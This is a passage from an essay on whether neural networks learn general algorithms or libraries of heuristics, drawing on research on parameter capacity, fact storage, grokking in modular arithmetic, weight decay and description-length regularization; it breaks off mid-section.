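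He also gives an example of specialization inside a single system. A 2017 translation program had thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the small networks came to specialize in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them. This design can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation, because most of the small networks are idle at any moment.

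Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service covers a tile of that space, and a request goes to the service whose tile is nearest. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a service that develops new services can build one to fill it. This takes more time and computation at first, but everyone can then use the new service. Behind the services that develop others, he imagines even broader and slower systems that do AI research. He concludes that such a collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", without a single agent in charge.

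This weakens the compression argument at step 2. The number of parameters is finite but can grow with each new domain, so nothing forces a network to learn what chemistry and accounting have in common. With the first section's invented figures, a shared reasoner became shorter than separate methods above 1,250 tasks. But a million separate methods of 1,000 bits each would take only 125 megabytes, and a developer with plenty of storage could ignore the saving.

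Data may be a more serious constraint. Each separate method has to be learned from examples, while a shared method could draw on examples from every task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Michaud and colleagues that broad training can provide the prerequisites for a narrow skill, which a system trained only on that skill would miss. Drexler expects services to share broad knowledge of the world and argues that translation would benefit from it, so his view doesn't require every component to have narrow knowledge. He also allows that optimization can favour compact, general learning systems.

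Events have only partly followed his proposal. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a group of interacting services. But Drexler also wrote in 2019 that it was difficult to imagine what generalization by a single system could mean across the full range of human knowledge. A large language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about chemistry with one set of parameters. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* still describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured workflows. This claim about how to organize AI systems could be true even if their components were general reasoners.

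### Specialists in the mind

Long before this debate, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby argued that the human mind contains many specialized mechanisms. *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) summarizes their case, which they had developed in more detail in earlier work, including *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992). A specialized mechanism can exploit the particular structure of its problem. For example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes because each predator requires a different response. The right response is to climb a tree for a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand up and look at the grass for a snake. One all-purpose alarm wouldn't tell them which to do.

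Their most relevant argument is about combinatorial explosion. A mind without any built-in knowledge of what matters would have to evaluate every alternative it could define, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem. Four possible actions at each of 20 steps allow more than a trillion plans, and checking them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30 years.

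The compression argument for a general reasoner relies on the same explosion in the number of possible inputs. Cosmides and Tooby add that a reasoner with no special knowledge is too slow to use. Rules about what is relevant save space and time, so their argument is a good reason to expect heuristics in any capable system. They also see no principled reason for evolution to prefer a parsimonious mind, since natural selection responds only to how well a design works. A developer who judges networks only by their performance has no direct reason to prefer a parsimonious one either.

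However, their argument only rules out a mind made entirely of general mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, as long as they are embedded among specialized ones. One example would be a general search that uses specialized heuristics to decide where to look first. People also play chess, program computers and learn statistics, none of which helped hunter-gatherers survive. Cosmides and Tooby reply that people probably draw on a wide and idiosyncratic mix of mechanisms for such problems, and that they generally perform poorly. This may explain why statistics is hard, but it doesn't explain very well how some people become excellent at it.

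### The long tail

The most obvious objection to a library is that the world contains too many rare situations. Michaud and colleagues' formula makes it possible to see how bad this could be. If each prediction calls for one skill, the table shows the share of predictions that would call for a skill the model lacks:

| Skills learned | $\alpha = 0.4$ (the artificial task) | $\alpha = 0.083$ (the Pythia models) |
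|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.02% | 17% |

A million skills cover nearly everything with the exponent from the artificial task, but even a billion leave a large gap with the exponent from language models. The second column of percentages is only a rough illustration, because real predictions seem to draw on several skills, and a model that lacks one may still give an acceptable answer. Still, it shows that the case for a library depends heavily on how often rare situations occur.

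Learning rare skills also takes rare examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models trained on the same text several times, and notes that repetition creates no new rare skills. Suppose a skill takes 100 examples to learn. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens could then learn skills that come up at least once every 150 billion tokens. Reading the text twice wouldn't change that, since the examples would be the same.

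Supporters of the library position can reply that rare situations may be unusual combinations of common skills. A thousand skills can form about 166 million groups of three. The addition library works this way, since none of its rules is specific to 347 + 508. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites a theoretical framework by Arora and Goyal in which a lower loss implies improvement on combinations of skills as well as individual ones. The reply is strong for problems that a vote among heuristics can settle, but weaker when skills have to be applied in a particular order, because the model then has to find the order.

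Another reply is that rare situations matter little on average. Cosmides and Tooby call it "irrelevant" that a general problem-solver might handle problems our ancestors rarely or never met, because only the problems they did meet could shape the mind. Similarly, a situation that comes up once in a billion tokens of training has almost no effect on the loss. This explains why a learner might end up with a library, but it doesn't make the library good enough for its users, because in driving or medicine the rare cases may matter most.

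### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019) has a more basic objection, which would apply even to a library that covered every known task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account the range of tasks, how different they are from what the system has met before, and how much knowledge and experience it started with. If two systems began with the same built-in knowledge and now play chess equally well, but one needed a thousand games to learn and the other needed a billion, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

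Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited data. His example is a hashtable that finds the stored situation most similar to each new one and repeats the action stored with it. If a computer can generate unlimited examples, as it can for any video game, developers only have to store enough situations that every new one has a close match. The system then plays well but generalizes no better than it did at the start. Such examples are much harder to get for real tasks. Chollet cites a report that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by simple imitation.

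OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet took such systems as evidence that the deep learning models of 2019 were conceptually similar to his hashtable, because their skill came from dense coverage and was fragile where the coverage ended.

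He also rejects the opposite view, that the mind starts blank and learns everything from experience. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna, yet people climb mountains and swim across lakes. In his view, human thinking likewise reaches well beyond the problems that shaped it but is still specialized for a certain range. His definition therefore allows built-in heuristics and does not require a universal reasoner.

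Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) supports judging the learning process instead of the results of training, partly because judging results favours large companies with more data. But the library position is a claim about competence, so its supporters can accept Chollet's definition and still argue that a system may be very useful without being intelligent in his sense. Drexler made a similar distinction between general learning and universal competence in a 2018 talk at EA Global. He noted that some well-known definitions of superintelligence are about competence,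 because they describe a system that outperforms people at every task.

That answer works as long as someone knows the tasks in advance. If broad competence includes tasks that nobody prepared for, the system also needs a way to acquire skills, which Drexler's services for developing new services are meant to provide. But a system that can build a working method for any new kind of task comes very close to general reasoning as defined in the first section. In 2019, human engineers did most of the work of building such methods. If AI systems take it over, Drexler's collection will contain general reasoning, although it may be spread over many fairly narrow components.

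### Enough for which inputs, and how often

Whether a library of heuristics is enough depends on the inputs and on how many errors are acceptable. The 300 rules for addition are right for every pair of numbers up to 999. For random pairs of numbers up to 9,999, the same rules give a complete answer only 2% of the time, because nearly all the sums are above 1,999. For the other pairs, the last-digit rules still work, so the library produces a number that may look plausible but has only its last digit right.

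The acceptable error rate also depends on the length of the task. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a task of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time, and it would need to get 99.9% right to succeed nine times out of ten. A library can reach higher accuracy by adding rules, but because of the long tail, each further improvement takes more of them. The system could instead check its work and try again when a step fails. Checking can be much easier than finding the answer, so a small addition to the library could make the system far more reliable on long tasks. But proposing steps, testing them and replacing the ones that fail is a simple form of search.

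## How tight the parameter budget is

Whether a library is enough also depends on how much room a network has for it. A network can store much less than its file size suggests, and Morris and colleagues tried to measure its capacity.

### Training on noise

A network can predict a text well because it has memorized that text, or because it has learned the patterns that such texts follow. Morris and colleagues divide the information in a model into unintended memorization, which is about its particular training set, and generalization, which is about the process that produced the data. They separate the two by comparing code lengths. Suppose a reference model that has learned English well but has never seen a certain sentence needs 60 bits to encode it, and the trained model needs only 45. The trained model has then memorized 15 bits about the sentence. In practice, the accuracy of this estimate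 depends on the reference model, because nobody knows the true process that generates English.

Random data avoid this problem. When every symbol is drawn at random, no string gives any information about another, so there is nothing to generalize. A string of 100 random bits takes 100 bits to encode, so a trained network that can encode it in 70 must have memorized the other 30. Morris and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large sets of random strings and added up these savings. The total grew with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they take as the network's capacity. At that capacity, a network with a million parameters could store 36,000 strings of 100 bits completely, or the equivalent of a tenth of each string if there were 360,000.

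Capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the storage raised capacity by only 9%. Both figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might fit more into the same network. They come from small networks of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The paper's larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, were used to test a different prediction, about how easily someone could tell whether a given text was in the training data.

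These measurements put the 32-gigabyte model's capacity at only about 3.6 gigabytes. The table of five-digit sums no longer fits, though the four-digit table would still use only about 5% of the space. The change hardly matters for conversation, where Shieber's critical length for this model drops from 38 characters to 35.

### Nineteen hundred to one

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, which is roughly 1,900 times its capacity. That is less than half a byte per token, too little for an ordinary copy of the text. But if a token averages four characters, Shannon's estimate of one bit per character gives 7.5 terabytes, so 7 terabytes is close to what an excellent compressor would need. It is therefore a fairer figure to compare with capacity than the 30 terabytes the data would take up at two bytes per token, which would raise the ratio above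 8,000.

The ratio falls quickly as models grow. The largest open models of 2026 have a trillion parameters or more. The table assumes that all the models trained on the same 15 trillion tokens and stored 3.6 bits per parameter:

| Parameters | Capacity | Data divided by capacity | Training tokens per bit of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | 1,900 | 520 |
| 70 billion | 32 gigabytes | 220 | 60 |
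| 1 trillion | 0.45 terabytes | 16 | 4 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.72 terabytes | 10 | 2.6 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the measurement, since a trillion parameters is 50,000 times as many as the largest network in the capacity experiments had. A newer model has probably trained on more text, which would raise its ratio. Even at ten to one, though, the model cannot store everything, so step 3 holds for every row.

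Morris and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary text. The networks memorized more as the training set grew, until it exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorization decreased and the networks began to generalize. The 2025 preprint calls this grokking, a late jump from memorized answers to correct answers on unseen inputs, but the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *How much can language models memorize?*, doesn't use the word.

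This seems to support the compression argument directly, because it attributes the general patterns to the shortage of space. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, disagree about the order of events. They invented a language of 60 words in six groups of ten. Every sentence has one word from each group, with the first five groups in a fixed order and a word from the sixth at the beginning or the end. The first five groups allow 100,000 combinations, and the training set contained half of them. Someone who knew only the grammar would need 20.9 bits to encode a sentence, while someone who knew only the list of words would need 35.4.

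In networks of three sizes, loss on training sentences and on unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits from the start of training. The networks therefore learned general patterns first, before any of them could have run out of space. With further training, the smallest network stayed close to the grammar. The other two went below 20.9 bits on the training sentences and got worse on unseen ones, and this effect was much stronger in the largest.

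Capacity may explain why the results differed with network size. Remembering which half of the 100,000 combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. By a rough count, the three networks have 1,900, 30,000 and 210,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits each they could hold about 7,000, 110,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest had too little room for the list, the middle one had just enough, and the largest had plenty. A network may find a rule even when it has room for the list, but a shortage of room can stop it from later replacing the rule with the list. However, each training sentence appeared 128 times, so the larger networks had far more opportunity to memorize it than a model would have with most sentences on the web.

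### Facts that no rule can shorten

A model can predict a text well without being able to reproduce it, so a ratio of 1,900 doesn't mean the model must contain rules 1,900 times shorter than what they describe. Much of the information in a text is in the choice of words, which the model can leave uncertain. But the model does need facts, many of which follow no pattern.

To measure how many facts a network can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies. For each person, a program picked a birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100 and an employer from 263. Together with a random pronoun, these choices contain about 48 bits of information. The biography also named the city where the person worked, but this added no information because the employer's headquarters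 determined it. The program could reword a biography each time it appeared, so a network could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, a network stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter. After 100 exposures, it stored 1 bit. With some further training, the networks could also use the facts to answer questions. At 2 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store the facts about roughly 300 million of these people.

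Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which together contain about 20 billion words. At five characters per word and one bit per character, the text would take about 100 billion bits, but they believe the knowledge in it takes less than 14 billion. If they are right, a model 1,900 times too small to store its training text could still have room for the knowledge in an encyclopedia.

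Their results also suggest that networks store knowledge less efficiently when the training data are poor. In one experiment, seven of every eight training tokens were junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, like a web page's domain name, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The budget for any one kind of knowledge therefore depends on the training data as well as the number of parameters.

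The world also contains many more facts than an encyclopedia. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Many ask what year an institution such as a university or museum opened. If the year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, the answer takes about 9 bits to store, and reasoning can't reduce that. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Letting models reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure facts.

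The choice of questions may exaggerate the effect of model size. Li graded their difficulty with six models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removed about 15% of the candidate questions, all of which would have counted against a smooth relation between size and knowledge. The paper is also a preprint by a single author at a company.

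This selection doesn't explain the paper's most interesting result so easily. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. But at a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Li concludes that better training can compress skills but not facts. The result also suggests that the parameter limit didn't hold back reasoning in the older models. If a 2026 model reasons better than a 2024 model of the same size, the older one probably had room for better methods that its training failed to find. Part of the gain may come from training on similar questions, though, and the developers reported the GPQA scores themselves.

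Storing facts takes space in a network, but Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that using some of that space for rare cases is often worthwhile. In his definition, a learner memorizes an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. A collection of animal photographs might contain a single picture of some rare breed, and the learner can't tell whether the picture is typical of the breed or a labelling error. But many rare breeds may together make up a tenth of the photographs it meets later, and a learner that ignored single examples would do badly on that tenth.

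*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, describes a later theorem that a learner must memorize such single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. It adds that memorization does harm if too many labels are wrong, and that nobody knows how far the theory applies to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them. For example, a model that had memorized one rare word and one rare idiom could understand a sentence that contained both. On this view, memorized cases are useful parts of a heuristic library.

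### More room inside and outside the network

Mixture-of-experts models, like the 2017 translation program that Drexler described, can have some extra parameters with little extra computation because they use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such networks with 32 experts. The networks used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary networks. Li likewise found that the total number of parameters is a better predictor of what a mixture-of-experts model knows than the number active at once.

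Larger models also seem to rely more on what they have stored. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted a memorized fact, such as the capital of a country. Larger models were more likely to answer from memory, though the pattern varied widely between model families.

A model also doesn't need to store facts in its weights if the user includes them in the prompt. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compared the two kinds of storage for Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its weights amount to about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token in the prompt, or 35 million times as much. The 0.07 figure counts every bit of the weights. Counting only 3.6 bits per parameter would give about 0.017.

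Search tools and databases do something similar, but they don't automatically free any space, because a model keeps the facts it learned in training after someone connects it to a search engine. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) stored facts in a database and excluded the retrieved values from the training loss. Memorizing those values did not reduce the loss, so the model learned to look them up instead. They report that these models performed competitively with significantly larger ones. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the structured database with an index with no fixed format, and the model learns when to search as it learns to predict text.

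Moving facts into external storage loosens the parameter budget unless the developer also shrinks the network. The freed parameters could equally hold a general algorithm or more heuristics. Storing facts externally doesn't make a giant lookup table of conversations feasible, because there are far more possible conversations than facts.

### A smaller core

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks that models would reason better if they remembered less. He told Patel that training on internet text does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it sets up the small algorithms that let the network solve problems. He suspects that the knowledge is "holding back the neural networks" because they rely on it too much and so do badly on anything unlike the internet. He wants researchers to remove it, leaving what he calls a cognitive core. According to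 Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a summary of the interview, he speculated that the core might need only about a billion parameters. A definition quoted in the forum post *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* gives the size as "a few billion".

His example is nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from scratch. Training runs on eight processors, and he had written his own routine to keep their calculations in step. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard component instead. He said they had "too much memory" of how people usually write such programs.

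This may describe the failure well, but the excess memory involved is more like a heuristic than a stored fact. A rule such as "programs that train on several processors use the standard component" is nearly always right. A smaller network might lose the opening dates of bridges but keep that rule, because a common rule improves its predictions more often than a rare fact does. In that case, removing facts would not weaken its reliance on the rule. Feldman's argument and the work on composition also suggest that some memorized cases help with new ones, so one would have to know which knowledge to remove.

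There is some evidence for the other half of Karpathy's view, that good reasoning may not need much space. GPQA scores have risen at fixed model size, and experiments that compress a network's internal signals during training offer weaker support. In *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, Yu (2025) trained a network to multiply numbers of up to three digits and tested it on numbers of four to six digits. Training phases that penalized complicated internal signals cut the loss on the longer numbers by 35%, from 4.33 to 2.82. But if Yu used the usual units for this loss, a random guess among ten digits would score 2.3, so the improved network apparently still couldn't multiply the longer numbers. The experiment also left the parameter budget unchanged, because the penalty applied to the network's internal signals.

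### What the remaining space can hold

Li divides a model's parameters into those that hold facts, procedures and language. Nobody has measured the shares for a real model. If procedures get only a tenth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, they have 2.9 billion bits, enough for 29 million heuristics of 100 bits each. The 300 rules that add any two numbers up to 999 would take one part in 100,000 of those bits, so the budget wouldn't force the network to replace them.

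The 25-gigabyte library for ten-digit sums is about seven times the model's total capacity. The 1,900 rules that pass carries from column to column produce the same sums and take only 190,000 bits. The budget therefore forces the rules to build on each other's results, but it doesn't force the network to use one set of rules for every column. A trillion-parameter model could store even the 25-gigabyte library in about 6% of its capacity.

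A full network would still gain something by shortening its methods, because the saved bits could hold facts. If carrying takes 5,000 bits, the invented figure from the previous section, replacing the 300-rule library saves 25,000 bits, enough for about 2,800 opening dates. There will always be more facts to store, so this pressure weakens as networks grow but never disappears. By Zipf's law, a common rule of thumb for such data, the millionth most frequent fact comes up a thousand times less often than the thousandth. A trillion-parameter model has room for 125 times as many facts as the 8-billion-parameter model, so the next fact it could store comes up about 125 times less often, and a saved bit is about that much less useful.

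The budget favours a general algorithm most clearly for tasks with a very wide range of inputs that come up often enough to be worth the space. If broad competence includes many such tasks, a network should have an algorithm, or something close to one, for each of them. The case for a single reasoner shared by all tasks is much weaker, because the million separate methods imagined in the previous section would take up only about 3.5% of what the 8-billion-parameter model can store and less than 0.03% of what a trillion-parameter model could.

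## What networks learn when compression is imposed

A network with room for a library of special-case methods may still learn a general algorithm if its training favours short solutions. Researchers have studied this mostly on small tasks, because they know the exact rule, can vary the compression pressure and can check whether a network has learned the rule or only an approximation.

### Adding on a clock

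Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. On a clock with $p$ hours, the sum of $a$ and $b$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the full table of $p^2$ sums with the single rule that produces all of them. Researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest.

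In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks soon learned the training part of such tables perfectly but failed on the rest. After many more training steps, the networks suddenly got the rest right too, a late jump known as grokking.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network adds. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), they and several other groups found that it places the numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. The procedure uses school trigonometry:

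1. Choose a frequency $k$. Represent $a$ by the angle $x = 2\pi k a / p$ and $b$ by the angle $y = 2\pi k b / p$, and store the cosine and sine of each.
2. Combine them using $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$ and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the position of the sum on the circle. A full turn changes nothing, so the wrapping happens automatically.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
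4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the highest total.

On a clock with 7 hours and a frequency of 1, the number 5 is five sevenths of a turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make one full turn and two sevenths, so the answer is 2. It scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. A frequency of 40 lowers their score to −0.61, but an answer 17 places away then scores 0.99. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer scores 2 in total, its neighbours 0.39 and the answers 17 places away 1.58. A few more frequencies widen the gap.

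This is a general algorithm for its task, since one procedure covers every pair. It resembles the 300-rule library for ordinary addition, because each frequency gives evidence against some of the wrong answers and the network combines that evidence to choose an answer. However, it needs only a few frequencies to cover all 12,769 pairs. The procedure works only for the 113-hour clock, because the weights store that clock's angles, and a 127-hour clock would need new training.

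### The size of a network as it learns

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress a network at each stage of its training. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. For addition they used a fifth of the table, or about 2,550 pairs. Each answer takes 6.8 bits, so storing them all takes about 17,400 bits. By a rough count the network has 226,000 parameters, and at 3.6 bits each it could hold more than forty times as much. The parameter limit therefore doesn't force the network to learn the rule instead of memorizing the answers, so whatever favours the rule must come from how the network trains.

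Running the parameters through an ordinary file compressor reveals almost nothing, because they contain so much random detail left over from their starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first replace each layer with one that combines fewer independent patterns and round the parameters to a coarse grid, then apply the compressor. They search for the settings that give the smallest file while keeping the network's loss within 1 of the original. The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those the compressor produces on its own.

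In networks trained with regularization, compressed size rose while the network memorized, peaked, and fell as the network began to get unseen pairs right. Networks trained without regularization never began to get unseen pairs right, and their compressed size stayed high. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in modular arithmetic, where other measures of complexity dropped together.

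This is probably the clearest example so far of a network replacing a long description with a shorter one. But a loss tolerance of 1 is generous when random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so the measured size is that of a rough copy of the network. Even the smallest copies were too large for a formula like the Occam bound to guarantee anything about errors on new pairs. And although the size falls as the network generalizes, this doesn't show that one causes the other.

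An ideal compressor would learn the trigonometric procedure first whenever it was shorter than the list of answers. If the procedure took 10,000 bits in the network's code (a hypothetical figure), it would be shorter once the training set passed about 1,470 pairs, or 12% of the table. The addition network had 2,550 pairs and still learned the list first, presumably because gradient descent finds a list more easily. DeMoss and colleagues regard the long delay before it generalized as a sign of poor regularization. Networks trained on the invented language of Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott learned the general pattern first, so the order depends on the task and the training, and description length alone doesn't predict it.

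### What weight decay contributes

The usual form of regularization is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each training step. Training restores the parameters that improve the predictions, and the rest shrink toward zero. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the strength of the decay is $\lambda$, a parameter that isn't restored falls to about 37% of its size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, that takes 1,000 steps. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives the delay before generalization from this rate, with a correction for momentum (the tendency of training to keep moving in its previous direction). The delays he measured in modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

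According to *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026), Power and colleagues had already found weight decay to be the most effective way to induce grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten training runs at each of eight strengths, on a clock with 97 hours and with a learning rate of 0.001:

| Strength of weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average steps until they did |
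|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Networks learn the rule sooner as weight decay increases from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.01, the same trend would put the delay at more than 100,000 steps, so those runs may have ended too early. Above 1.0, weight decay interferes with learning. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps this boundary in more detail, using 7,560 runs of arithmetic on a 23-hour clock with different combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Some networks memorized and stayed there, some grokked, some never fitted the training data, and some learned the training data and then forgot it. In the paper's examples, the network that forgot had about ten times as much weight decay as the one that grokked.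 *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise concludes that weight decay largely determines whether and when grokking occurs, while the network's design mainly affects speed and stability.

These results fit the compression argument well if weight decay works by removing the memorized answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* supports this reading. It describes a network that first memorizes, then goes through two stages in which weight decay removes leftover noise and reduces the network to a few clean frequencies.

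Other results suggest that generalization doesn't depend on small weights. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalized in modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the overall size of their weights grew. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), penalties on other quantities also produced grokking, and weaker penalties delayed it. When the penalty was on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the sum of their squares, which weight decay keeps down, increased during generalization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that delayed generalization doesn't require weight decay, although regularization can determine whether the model reaches a given level of accuracy. DeMoss and colleagues note that a network can store a great deal in the fine detail of its parameters even when weight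 decay keeps them small. This supports Maxwell's earlier objection that a function with small weights need not have a short description.

Weight decay may also help for a reason unrelated to simplicity. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. If the right answer on the 113-hour clock leads each of the others by 25 points, the wrong answers have a combined probability of less than two in a billion, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to exactly zero. Learning then stops, whether or not the network has found the rule. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that the main roles of weight decay are to prevent such rounding errors and to stop the network from merely scaling up its scores. On this view, weight decay mostly keeps training going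 long enough for the network to find the rule.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) offers a more direct test by continuing to train a network that has already grokked a task with nested brackets, using four settings of weight decay. The network kept its accuracy without decay, while its weights continued to shrink with decay. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the compression after grokking but not the generalization. The test shows that the network can keep the rule it learned without compression pressure. But because the decay stopped only after the network had found the rule, the test is much less informative about whether the pressure helped the network find it.

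In many of these set-ups, regularization clearly makes a network more likely to learn the rule and helps it learn the rule sooner. It is still unclear whether it does so by shortening the network's description, because the penalties used only loosely track description length.

### Starting from the perfect answer

One way to close that gap is to penalize description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all correctly nested sequences of brackets. The experiments start with networks that already solve the task perfectly and continue training them under four different objectives to see whether they stay perfect. The first is the MDL objective, the total length of the two-part code. The second and third add a penalty to the usual loss, on either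 the sum of the absolute weights (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). The fourth is the usual loss alone.

The MDL objective kept the perfect networks or made them smaller, with two partial exceptions. For brackets of two kinds and a toy fragment of English, the networks ended about 2% away from the best possible score. Under the other three objectives, the networks moved from the perfect solution to approximations.

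Suppose that strings in the language end at each possible point with probability 0.3, and that the training sample contains 320 endings in 1,000 such points. Predicting 0.32 instead of 0.3 saves about 1.4 bits over the whole sample, so training on the usual loss will move the prediction to 0.32. But with numerator and denominator written in binary, 8/25 takes nine digits and 3/10 takes six. Under the MDL objective, the prediction therefore stays at 3/10, because the change would add 3 bits and save only 1.4. A network makes many such predictions, and without a penalty for extra digits it can gradually replace the exact rule with chance frequencies in its sample.

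The L1 and L2 penalties depend on a weight's size rather than the number of digits needed to write it, so they penalize a weight of 100 far more than a weight of 0.3718. An exact rule may need large weights to make a sharp decision between "valid" and "invalid", and these penalties push such weights down.

This experiment is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters, and that a real length penalty can make the general algorithm a stable endpoint for training. It is weaker evidence about how large models learn. The networks started with the solution, and keeping it was easier than finding it. The experiments also used gradient descent only with the other objectives, because the number of digits in a weight changes in jumps, which leaves no slope to follow.

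Theorists are working on better measures of a network's description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a program's length is easy to count, but that it is unclear how to do the same for the function a network computes. It proves that suitable description-length objectives for transformers exist, with guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends MDL to neural networks and links it to the local learning coefficient, which is, roughly, lower when a network's parameters can change more freely without harming its performance. This makes Wentworth's argument about volume more precise by connecting the space a solution occupies with the length of its description.

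### When the shortest rule changes with the data

Modular addition and formal languages are favourable cases because the exact rule is short and no other rule predicts the answers better. In the handwritten-digit experiments by Marty and colleagues, several rules compete. The networks had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape was the reliable clue, and its colour was misleading. A watermark could also reveal which source an image came from, but only if the network memorized many patterns.

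To compare the networks with an ideal two-part compressor, the researchers estimated the length of each rule in bits. They trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up the extra bits each new batch of examples took to encode before the network had learned the rule. They then calculated the amount of data at which one rule should overtake another and compared it with the amount at which trained networks actually switched. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

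The following invented figures combine their two experiments in one example:

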